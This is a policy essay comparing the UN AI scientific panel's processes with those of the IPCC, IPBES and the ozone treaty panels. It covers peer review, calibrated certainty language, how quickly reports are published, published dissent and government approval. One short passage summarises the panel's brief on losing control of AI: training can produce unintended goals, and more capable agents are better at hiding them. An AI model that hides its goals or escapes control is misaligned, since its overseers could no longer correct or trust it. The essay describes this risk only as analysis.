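Under the procedures, writers may use sources without peer review because the field moves so fast, but they are instructed to cite "only high-quality sources" and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The procedures do not define high quality, so the writers have to check each paper as a journal's reviewers would have, for example by asking whether the data are available and whether anyone has repeated the result. The IPCC's writers skipped this step when they wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. They took the claim from a campaign group's report and kept it even though reviewers had queried the passage.

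Bengio's team added two shorter updates in 2025, one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards in November. The 2024 procedures cover only the first edition, so they don't specify how much review an update needs.

### The UN AI Panel: forty authors and four months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in June (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Members ranked the seven working groups and joined the ones where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

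Members settled much of the structure at a three-day meeting in Madrid in April. They also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members then met two or three times a week. The writing took about six weeks. According to a UN transcript, Ressa told reporters that the data ran through May.

The process seems to have lacked outside review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions over 60 virtual meetings of its own members and calls the result a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". Bengio said in June that the Panel might set up such consultation. The Panel's 40 members come from different fields and can catch many of one another's mistakes, but most are not economists and would have had trouble checking the passages on jobs. An outside labour economist would probably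 have noticed that the summary gave the wrong comparison year for its figure on new jobs.

By comparison, the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments on its drafts. Four months would be too short for the IPCC's review process, in which authors must answer every comment in writing and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers.

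The Panel describes its text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used almost the same disclaimer in 2024 but claimed a "majority consensus", which at least means that more than half agreed. Because "broad" has no such threshold, a reader can't tell whether a given sentence in the Panel's text had the support of all forty members or of twenty-five.

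Published rules of procedure would help, but the Panel does not appear to have published any. Its website lists the report and the September brief as publications, but no rules. The resolution left the Panel to write its own because, as Oweke explains, governments could not agree on detailed principles. At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel resolves genuine scientific disagreements and how it would show them in its report. In July, Tucker and colleagues asked how much agreement counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.

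The EU requires its own AI panel to be more explicit about how it works. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires that panel to adopt rules by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including the "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This is quick, but it treats members who were too busy to read the text as supporting it. The UN AI Panel must have some working habits to have finished on time, and writing them down would take a few pages.

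### How the climate panel states certainty

Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to use "calibrated" language, in which each term for a degree of certainty has a fixed meaning. The best-known system is the IPCC's, which has two scales and has been in use in its present form since 2010.

The first scale is confidence. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when the evidence is limited and agreement is low. For combinations in between, authors use their judgement and must record how they reached it.

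The second scale is likelihood, which ties ordinary words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Likelihood and confidence need separate scales because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. If you have tested a coin thousands of times, you can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. If you haven't tested the coin and it may be bent, you might still say 50%, but with low confidence. The IPCC normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement.

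### Applying the method to an AI claim

The Panel, for example, reports that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR, which publishes the best-known estimates, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time.

The first step is to state the claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC found that some statements assigned high confidence were too vague to refute. "AI is advancing rapidly" would have the same problem, and giving a doubling time, such as four to seven months, would make it specific enough to check.

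The next step is to rate the evidence, and "medium" seems fair. METR has tested many models over several years with a published method, but most of the data come from one organisation, the tasks have clear measures of success that much real work lacks, and few are long enough to challenge the newest models. Agreement is also medium, because other measures show fast progress too, but researchers disagree about the rate and how far it carries over to messier work. Medium evidence and medium agreement give medium confidence, which is too low for a likelihood term.

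Small changes to the claim change the result. The ratings in this table are illustrative, and other authors could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems complete much longer software tasks than three years ago | Robust | High | Very high | None needed, as this has already happened |
| The length has been doubling every four to seven months | Medium | Medium | Medium | None |
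| The length will at least double in the next year | Medium | High | High | Likely |
| The same doubling time will hold for 6.5 years | Limited | Low | Very low | None |

The Panel wrote that "if this rate of improvement continues", agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. That is true, but readers have to guess how likely the rate is to continue. Under the IPCC's method, the Panel would have had to judge that likelihood or explain why it couldn't.

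In its September brief, the Panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and the IPCC's rules would not have required one. The Panel could still have stated its confidence in each step of the argument, such as the claims that training can produce unintended goals and that more capable agents are better at hiding them.

Readers can misinterpret the fixed vocabulary even in climate assessments. David Budescu and colleagues tested it on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem, and the Panel could do that from the start.

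### The arithmetic of delay

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over a delay of *t* months. Over a year, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months, and eight times if it doubles every four months.

| Delay | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
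| The Panel's September brief, from Hugging Face's disclosure to publication | 2.2 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| *Preliminary Report*, from first meeting to publication | 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| A one-year cycle | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| A three-year cycle, as at IPBES | 36 | 35 times | 512 times |
| A 6.5-year cycle, as at the IPCC | 78 | About 2,300 times | About 740,000 times |

The Panel's schedule is reasonably fast by this measure. The data in its July report ended in May, so by the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown three to seven times. A minister who knew of this change could still make some use of the old report, but not of an AI report produced on the IPCC's timetable.

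The extrapolation also stops making sense in the last row. Starting from tasks that take a person one hour, after 6.5 years it reaches tasks that take between 2,300 hours (a little over a working year) and 740,000 hours (about 370 working years). Nobody could check the second figure, because METR's method depends on timing people. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, although their doubling times are only three months apart. Over one year, the same three-month difference produces a factor of about 2.4.

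The trend could also break if companies run short of money, chips or useful data. Bengio told reporters in July that he saw no evidence of a plateau but that progress could stall the next month. He also thought it might speed up as AI does more of the research. A test can also reach its maximum score while AI is still improving. Ressa reported that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. If scores kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach 100% in a little over seven months.

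Findings go out of date at different speeds. The Panel reports that AI's performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing, so a two-year-old account of it may still be roughly right. By contrast, Bengio pointed out that studies of jobs take a year or two to produce, and by then the length of tasks AI can complete may have grown anywhere from three to 64 times. Working faster would not let a panel remove that delay, but it could print the date of the AI systems studied next to each finding.

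### Faster publication and what it costs in review

Velasco and colleagues argue that AI assessments need faster reporting cycles than older panels have used, and new methods for handling very large amounts of evidence. A panel can report faster in several ways, but each reduces the amount of checking.

Short briefs are the simplest to produce, since a brief on one incident needs fewer authors and sources than an annual report, but Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs face less scientific scrutiny. In the September brief, the Panel compared the agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology. Tucker and colleagues object to this kind of language. Whether or not the objection is right, a sceptical outside reviewer would have raised it before publication, and the Panel could have answered it in the text.

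Lack of time is a weak reason to leave out such a reviewer. Two weeks of outside review would have delayed the brief from 67 days to 81. Over two weeks, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about 5% to 8%. Review by five people with a strict deadline would be well worth that delay, except perhaps for an urgent warning, which the Panel could publish before adding the reviews.

Rolling updates keep an assessment current by revising the existing document instead of writing a new one. The World Health Organization revised its guideline on COVID-19 drugs more than a dozen times. It advised against remdesivir in November 2020, then recommended it for some patients in April 2022 after a new trial. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to update its September brief in a similar way, posting new versions at the same link and listing the old ones so readers can see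 what changed. If reviewers check only the new passages, an updated paragraph may contradict a chapter that no one has reopened. An occasional full edition, with a full review, would catch such contradictions.

Standing working groups save time because their members already know the literature when a new development occurs. But members also get used to their own conclusions, and they are not the best judges of whether a chapter they wrote is out of date. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal, proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. The Panel's seven groups average fewer than six, so if one or two members are busy, almost no one may be following a subject. Adding outside experts to each group would help with both problems, though somebody would have to vet them for conflicts of interest.

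AI can also help screen the literature, which the Panel reports may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. The evidence for this seems thin, since the most relevant item in the Panel's references is a 2024 study in the *Journal of Dentistry*. Screening also only involves deciding which papers to read, which is easier than judging whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data.

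The main danger is that the software discards relevant papers and no one notices. Suppose it rejects 6,000 of 10,000 papers, and the staff read a random 300 of the rejects and find nothing relevant. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejects were relevant, but that could still mean almost 60 missed papers. A panel that used a company's model to select evidence would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be relying on a product of the industry it assesses. Running two models from different companies, and having people read every paper on which they disagree, would reduce both risks and still save much of the reading time.

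### One agreed voice or published dissent

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. Tucker and colleagues say the *Preliminary Report* presents a "smoothed" consensus instead. Ressa's description of the result as the minimum level of the Panel's concern partly supports their criticism.

Negotiation among forty people makes a text cautious, but the text is a "floor" only if the claims that were cut were the alarming ones. Some members may have wanted to say that a particular danger was overblown, or that a benefit was larger than the evidence could prove, and lost the argument. Readers can't know how far the members' views spread in either direction.

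There are good reasons to publish a single agreed view. Ressa hopes that the report will bring governments back to "the same reality", and a document with forty opinions would not do that. If 38 members agree on a finding and two dissent, a company that dislikes the finding will quote the two, and news reports may give each side equal space. Tobacco companies spent decades exploiting small disagreements among scientists like this. Having no way to attach a dissent may also improve the drafting, because members who disagree have to persuade their colleagues or find wording that everyone can accept.

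But agreement can mislead when experts leave out what they can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC did not think the science could support a figure. The IPCC stated this, but many readers took 59 centimetres for the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the pursuit of consensus had hidden the risk policymakers most needed to hear about.

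The IPCC handled the same problem better in 2021. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. The low-confidence label made the sentence acceptable to sceptics, and including the figure made it acceptable to those who were more worried, so no author had to write a dissent.

The UN AI Panel could often do the same, but not when members disagree about how to interpret the evidence. In the September brief, it recorded that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, but it did not explain why. The two groups might expect different capabilities, judge today's safeguards differently, or mean different things by "plausible". The Panel also did not say how its own members divide on the question.

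A short statement of dissent could supply that by giving the number of members who disagree, their main reason, and the evidence that would change their minds. The number matters most, because without it readers could mistake two dissenters for twenty. Names could be optional, since some members live in countries where public disagreement is risky. The Panel could also require, say, four signatures before it prints a dissent, which would exclude concerns held by only one or two members while still letting a tenth of the members be heard.

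## Whether governments should approve the findings

The UN AI Panel publishes a text once its members agree on it. At the IPCC, government delegates must first go over the summary of each report with its authors, line by line, and look for a version that every delegation can accept. Supporters of government approval say it commits states to the findings, while critics say it dilutes the science, and the IPCC's record contains good examples of both.

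### What governments approve

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the IPCC in 1988. The General Assembly endorsed it that December and asked for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" of climate change, its effects and realistic responses. The panel's members are 195 governments, which meet as a plenary to choose which reports to commission, agree on each outline, set the budget and elect the scientists who lead the work. Other scientists, mostly unpaid, write the reports.

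The IPCC's rules (2018) reserve government "approval", meaning "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement", for the summaries for policymakers, which run to about 30 pages. Governments "accept" the full reports, which can exceed 1,000 pages each, without debating the wording. Delegates can therefore take a sentence out of a summary but not out of the chapter behind it. This gives the science only limited protection, because ministers and journalists read the summaries and hardly anyone outside the field reads a whole chapter.

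According to the IPCC (2024), a government that endorses a report acknowledges that it is a definitive assessment and that its authors followed the agreed procedures. Endorsement does not commit the government to any action.

Approval was difficult from the start. In *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation of the sessions, Hughes describes two meetings from 1990. Delegates from 35 countries collegially approved the summary on physical science in three days. The meeting on the overall synthesis, which also covered what to do about climate change, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other from the podium.

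### An approval session: Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented session took place in Berlin in April 2014 and covered mitigation, or ways to cut emissions. Governments had already sent written comments on a draft of the summary. After receiving such comments, authors have about two weeks to revise the text, and they do much of the work at the venue in the last few days. Delegations may receive the new version only an hour before the session opens. This timing is deliberate, since delegations could prepare stronger objections if they had longer, but when they have less time they start the week by complaining.

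Staff project the text on a screen in the hall and highlight the passage under discussion. Its authors sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each change is consistent with the underlying chapter. If nobody asks to speak, the chair moves on.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how the IPCC handles objections. If only a few delegations are dissatisfied, they meet the authors in a "huddle", often at the back of the room. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If only a few states still object afterwards, the IPCC can record their disagreement in the summary or the minutes, but if many do, it usually removes the disputed sentence or figure.

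The hardest dispute in Berlin was over graphs that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were rising. The Kyoto Protocol had required cuts only from developed countries, and governments were then negotiating its successor, which became the Paris Agreement. Developed countries wanted the income groups, but several developing countries with fast-growing economies opposed them and said openly that negotiators would use the summary in the talks. A contact group met over three days but failed to agree, so the plenary deleted the graphs and the accompanying paragraphs.

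IPCC authors can refuse to endorse a claim that their chapter contradicts. According to De Pryck, changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But authors can't stop governments from deleting a true statement, and they have only weak grounds for refusing a vaguer one, because it is usually true as well.

Authors do have some informal power. Later in 2014, when delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, the philosopher John Broome and his fellow authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative. A government that objects alone is also in a weak position. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia dropped its objection to one sentence when the alternative was a footnote naming it as the only dissenter. A footnote would not have threatened the coalition in Berlin, because its members were not objecting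 alone. The authors there published the deleted graphs in *Science*.

### Comparing drafts with approved texts

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the government drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and from 2013–14 with the approved versions. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. The mitigation summary from Berlin grew by 27% overall, even though delegates had deleted some of its most useful material. Some passages fared much better than others:

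| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total carbon emissions and the warming they cause (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic damage (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics (2014) | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation on mitigation (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous change (2014) | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

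Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. Its writers made 598 of them before the session, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288, made during the session, more often concerned policy relevance, coverage of examples and emphasis. On a standard measure of readability, four of the eight summaries became easier to read and four became harder.

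These figures are good evidence that delegates do not spend most of their time gutting the science. They are weaker evidence that little was lost. Christopher Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, so he was partly judging his own work. Counting words also misses changes of meaning. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed dropping "very" from the finding that human activity had very likely caused most of the recent warming. On the IPCC's scale, that one word is the difference between at least 90% and at least 66%. (It stayed in.)

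Drafts also can't show what authors left out because they expected governments to object. De Pryck notes that such self-censorship may occur, though authors sometimes keep a contested passage and defend it. They did so in 2013 with the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. According to Lahn's *Changing climate change* (2021), the authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea and prepared the evidence for each sentence in advance. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved. The passage nearly doubled in length (see the first row of the table).

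Governments continued to soften the text in the most recent reports. At the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to insert the word "unabated", which would limit a statement about fossil fuels to those burned without capturing the carbon. In 2023 Finland wanted the synthesis to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) notes that much of the synthesis's summary came word for word from other reports in the same cycle, but delegates still went through every line.

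Governments have mostly accepted statements about how the climate works, even uncomfortable ones, and have argued most over statements about which countries are responsible. If governments had to approve an AI assessment, they would probably accept a finding that capabilities are rising quickly. They would be more likely to object to a graph showing which countries' companies release models with the weakest safeguards.

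### Three years of argument over a timetable

Governments that control a panel's summaries usually control its calendar and budget too. The IPCC's seventh round of reports began in July 2023. In earlier rounds, governments took between seven months and two years to agree when the main reports would appear. This time, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), they had failed to agree on dates at six meetings in a row by October 2026, when the chair, Jim Skea, suspended a session in Addis Ababa and called it a "profound disappointment". The delegates had not agreed on a budget either.

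Governments disagree about whether all three main reports should come out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", when countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. An earlier Carbon Brief *Q&A* lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of a slower schedule. These countries argue that scientists and officials in poorer countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. Dozens of other countries, including small island states, want the reports before the stocktake. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate.

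Governments have argued about the schedule for almost three years, although the finish dates in the remaining proposals are at most ten months apart. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options still under discussion in Addis Ababa. The fastest would finish the last of the three reports in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading", because work would continue only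 "under very difficult conditions".

The dispute has not yet stopped the IPCC's scientific work, since drafting has continued throughout. A similar dispute would do more damage to a yearly AI report, because its evidence on capabilities can be badly out of date within months.

### How the 1.5°C report entered the negotiations

The IPCC's reports of 2013–14 helped to shape the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure for years because they feared for their survival. At the Paris conference, governments invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C, which few scientists had studied until then. It became a major field of research partly because governments had asked for the report.

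Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. It found that in scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The United States stated in the minutes that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

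At the Glasgow conference in 2021, however, all the parties, including those four, adopted a decision that recognised the need for the same 45% cut by 2030 and net zero around mid-century. The American government had changed by then, but the other three had not. A finding can rarely be traced so directly from an expert summary into an intergovernmental text. The decision did not compel anyone to make the cuts, and global emissions have not fallen in line with it.

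Governments set up the biodiversity panel, IPBES, in 2012 and, as with the IPCC, they approve the summaries of its reports. IPBES also draws on indigenous and local knowledge, and a 25-member group of experts oversees the science. In 2019 its member governments approved the finding that around a million species face extinction. The global biodiversity framework that countries adopted in Montreal in 2022 cites the IPBES report for that figure.

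It is harder to say how much approval contributed in either case. Approval gave negotiators sentences their own colleagues had already accepted, which are easier to copy. But governments brought unapproved material to the first global stocktake in 2023 too, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the gap between climate pledges and climate goals. Approval also did not stop some governments from resisting the findings there. Climate Analytics (2025) writes that many countries with fossil fuel interests tried to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the stocktake and failed. The institute is hardly neutral, since its staff have sat on the delegation of Saint Kitts and Nevis at an IPCC approval session, but its account fits what happened in Katowice.

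### Comment without a veto, and the Oxford proposal

Neither of the main AI bodies needs governments to approve its findings. The UN AI Panel publishes without approval, and government nominees can only comment on the International AI Safety Report.

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel, Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed an arrangement partway between these and the IPCC's. The General Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, with the rest open to all, and by custom the leading AI countries would always be among the members. The council would approve a slate of 15 to 20 independent experts, any budget, and the annual report. It was modelled on the 35-state governing body of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the 36-state one of the International Civil Aviation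 Organization.

The experts would agree on the annual report by consensus and include every credible position. Any state on the council could then add a footnote of dissent, much as states attach reservations to treaties. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority for each amendment. It would try to approve the finished report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough. Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their own members were unanimous.

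Morse and colleagues preferred voting to the IPCC's consensus because a yearly report cannot wait until every objection is settled. They also thought an AI panel would deal with broad social questions on which political intervention was more justified. Their most useful idea may be that working groups would publish their own reports twice a year without the council's approval. Readers could then compare the experts' version with the one the states later approved.

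The Oxford plan gives the experts less protection than the IPCC gives its authors. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their evidence. Under the plan, two-thirds of the council could overrule the experts on any sentence, and the plan does not require the new wording to match the underlying research.

### Fifteen governments and one sentence

Suppose a draft AI assessment contains the sentence "Companies in two countries control most of the computing power used to train the most capable models." Fifteen governments want to change it to "Computing power is unevenly distributed among countries." The evidence supports both versions, but the governments' version omits how concentrated the computing power is, which a reader would most want to know.

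| Rule | Can the fifteen change the sentence? | What else can they do? | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC: consensus | Yes, if others give way | Hold out until the plenary deletes it | The vaguer sentence or none; the original remains in the chapter |
| UN AI Panel: no approval | No | Criticise it after publication, or seek a narrower mandate in 2027 | The original |
| Safety Report: comment only | Only by persuading the chair | Have objections printed | The original, perhaps with notes |
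| Oxford: two-thirds of 40 states | No, they need 27 votes | Add footnotes, or vote down the whole report | The original with footnotes, unless they bargain |

Under the IPCC's rule, the authors can't easily reject the new, vaguer sentence, because it is true. Other governments could defend the original, but late on the last night many would accept the vaguer one to get the summary finished.

Under the Oxford rule, a minority of states could still weaken a report at the final vote. If all 40 states take part, 15 votes against leave only 25 in favour, two short of the 27 needed to approve the report. Those 15 states could therefore offer to vote in favour in exchange for the softer sentence. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen to a report that fell short. They could close this gap by having the experts' text stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it.

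A larger bloc could rewrite the sentence. The Group of 77 represents 134 developing countries. If seats on the council matched the UN's membership, the group would have about 28 of the 40, one more than it would need to pass any amendment even if every other country objected. The group seldom agrees on everything, and guaranteed regional seats might change the numbers, but wealthy countries could still see that they might be outvoted.

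### What the two sides wanted, and what approval would buy

Positions in the UN negotiations reflected this difference in numbers. Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel, while the Global North opposed any government influence on it. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of the big technology companies, according to Oweke.

The developing countries had a reasonable case. Hughes found that 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the IPCC's last two rounds came from the United States, Germany and Britain. Approval is one of the few stages at which other countries can question what those authors chose to emphasise. The same worry applies to the UN AI Panel, since more than half of its members work in Western countries.

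In practice, approval has given most of that influence to a few governments. Of the 177 countries that sent anyone to the approval of an IPCC synthesis, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who can't attend two contact groups at once. In the three main sessions of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Small countries can still use the process well, and governments don't use it only to weaken the text. Three Caribbean states made another 6% of the interventions, often in support of the authors.

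The claim that approval secures commitment is true only in a narrow sense. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told heads of government that they had "full ownership" of its latest report. That did not prevent the dispute in Katowice. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving both the IPCC and IPBES, after taking part in approving the IPCC's summaries for more than three decades. Approval also involves only the officials who attend. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, legislators in Britain, one of the IPCC's most active members, have not fully absorbed one of its central messages. Approval does give diplomats wording they can reuse without reopening the science, and that helped in Glasgow and Montreal.

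That benefit depends on having a negotiation where governments can use the approved wording. AI has no equivalent of the climate convention, only the consultations on "common understandings" due before September 2027. Without a treaty at stake, governments might fight less over an AI summary than they did in Berlin, but they would also gain less from approving it. Line-by-line approval doesn't seem worthwhile for the UN AI Panel at present, because it would add months of government review to a yearly report and give the Panel's opponents a say over every sentence.

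To address Oweke's warning that isolation can make a panel irrelevant, the Panel could give governments three weeks to comment on its draft, keep the final say, and publish their comments with its replies. If AI negotiations become more serious, diplomats could choose the findings they need from the published report and approve those separately. They could still weaken the wording, but anyone could compare the approved text with the experts' original.

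## Expert bodies whose findings fed binding decisions

Government approval usually commits states only to agreed wording. But expert findings on ozone, radiation, food safety and nuclear testing helped change what states and companies are allowed to do. The table gives one example from each field.

| Field | Who assesses | Who makes the rule | What gives the rule force | From finding to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
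| Ozone | Three panels under the Montreal Protocol | The governments that have joined the treaty | The treaty itself | Panel reports in 1989; decision in 1990; in force in 1991 |
| Radiation | UNSCEAR | The IAEA, following an independent commission's advice | National or EU law | New risk estimate in 1988; EU law in effect by 2000 |
| Food safety | A joint committee of FAO and WHO experts | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members are states | World Trade Organization (WTO) law | Evaluation in 1987; standard in 1995; trade ruling in 1998 |
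| Nuclear testing | The Group of Scientific Experts | Treaty negotiators | A treaty that is not yet in force | Group founded in 1976; treaty opened for signature in 1996 |

### Ozone: governments that must consult experts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, while researchers were still arguing about what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

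The treaty's review clause, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, requires governments to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year. In the UN AI Panel's case, only the experts have a duty, not the governments.

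According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments endorsed the first panels in 1989 and merged two of them a year later, leaving three. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects people, crops and wildlife, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies how industry could manage without the controlled chemicals. Under the first terms of reference, a working group of governments combined the panels' reports and drafted the recommendations.

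The first round produced results quickly. In 1989 the technology experts judged that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Governments went slightly further in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase them out by then. The 1991 scientific assessment reported that ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people are outdoors. In November 1992 governments moved the deadline for developed countries forward to the start of 1996.

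They could move this fast because the Protocol has two procedures for changing its rules. An amendment, which is needed to control a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, as long as it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The London meeting used both procedures. Its faster timetable for CFCs took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, while its amendment adding new chemicals took until August 1992.

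### The engineers on the technology panel

Few governments can judge a company's claim that a chemical has no workable substitute, so the technology panel recruited people who ran the factories that used it. In the late 1980s, electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. Engineers from firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom joined the committee on solvents while they were testing alternatives in their own plants. Water-based cleaners and a solvent derived partly from citrus peel worked for many boards, and better soldering sometimes made cleaning unnecessary.

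These firms bought rather than sold CFCs, so a phase-out threatened their supply of a cleaning fluid but not their main business. They also learned from one another. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits these committees with much of the phase-out's speed, because the engineers solved practical problems for their employers while advising governments.

Phasing out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, went less smoothly. Growers and manufacturers had seats on that committee too, but for some crops they disagreed about whether any substitute was good enough. Developed countries were due to stop using the gas in 2005, but American strawberry growers and others obtained exemptions for more than a decade afterwards. The difference suggests that putting industry on a panel works much better when its members want to find a substitute than when they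 want to keep the product.

The technology panel still gives governments much of the detail they negotiate over. In July 2026 it presented an initial estimate of what poorer countries would need from the Protocol's fund over the next three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments settled in November on $695 million, including $360 million in new money. The panel's leaders told the July meeting that its advice was always policy-neutral. That overstates the neutrality of an estimate of how much rich countries should pay, although the estimate follows from targets that governments had already set.

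### What the ozone treaty has achieved

The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full one, projected that if current policies continue, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, puts the next full assessment at the end of 2026.

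The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead, and a panel that reported only on the latest season would have announced success in 2025 and failure in 2026. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still contained as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000.

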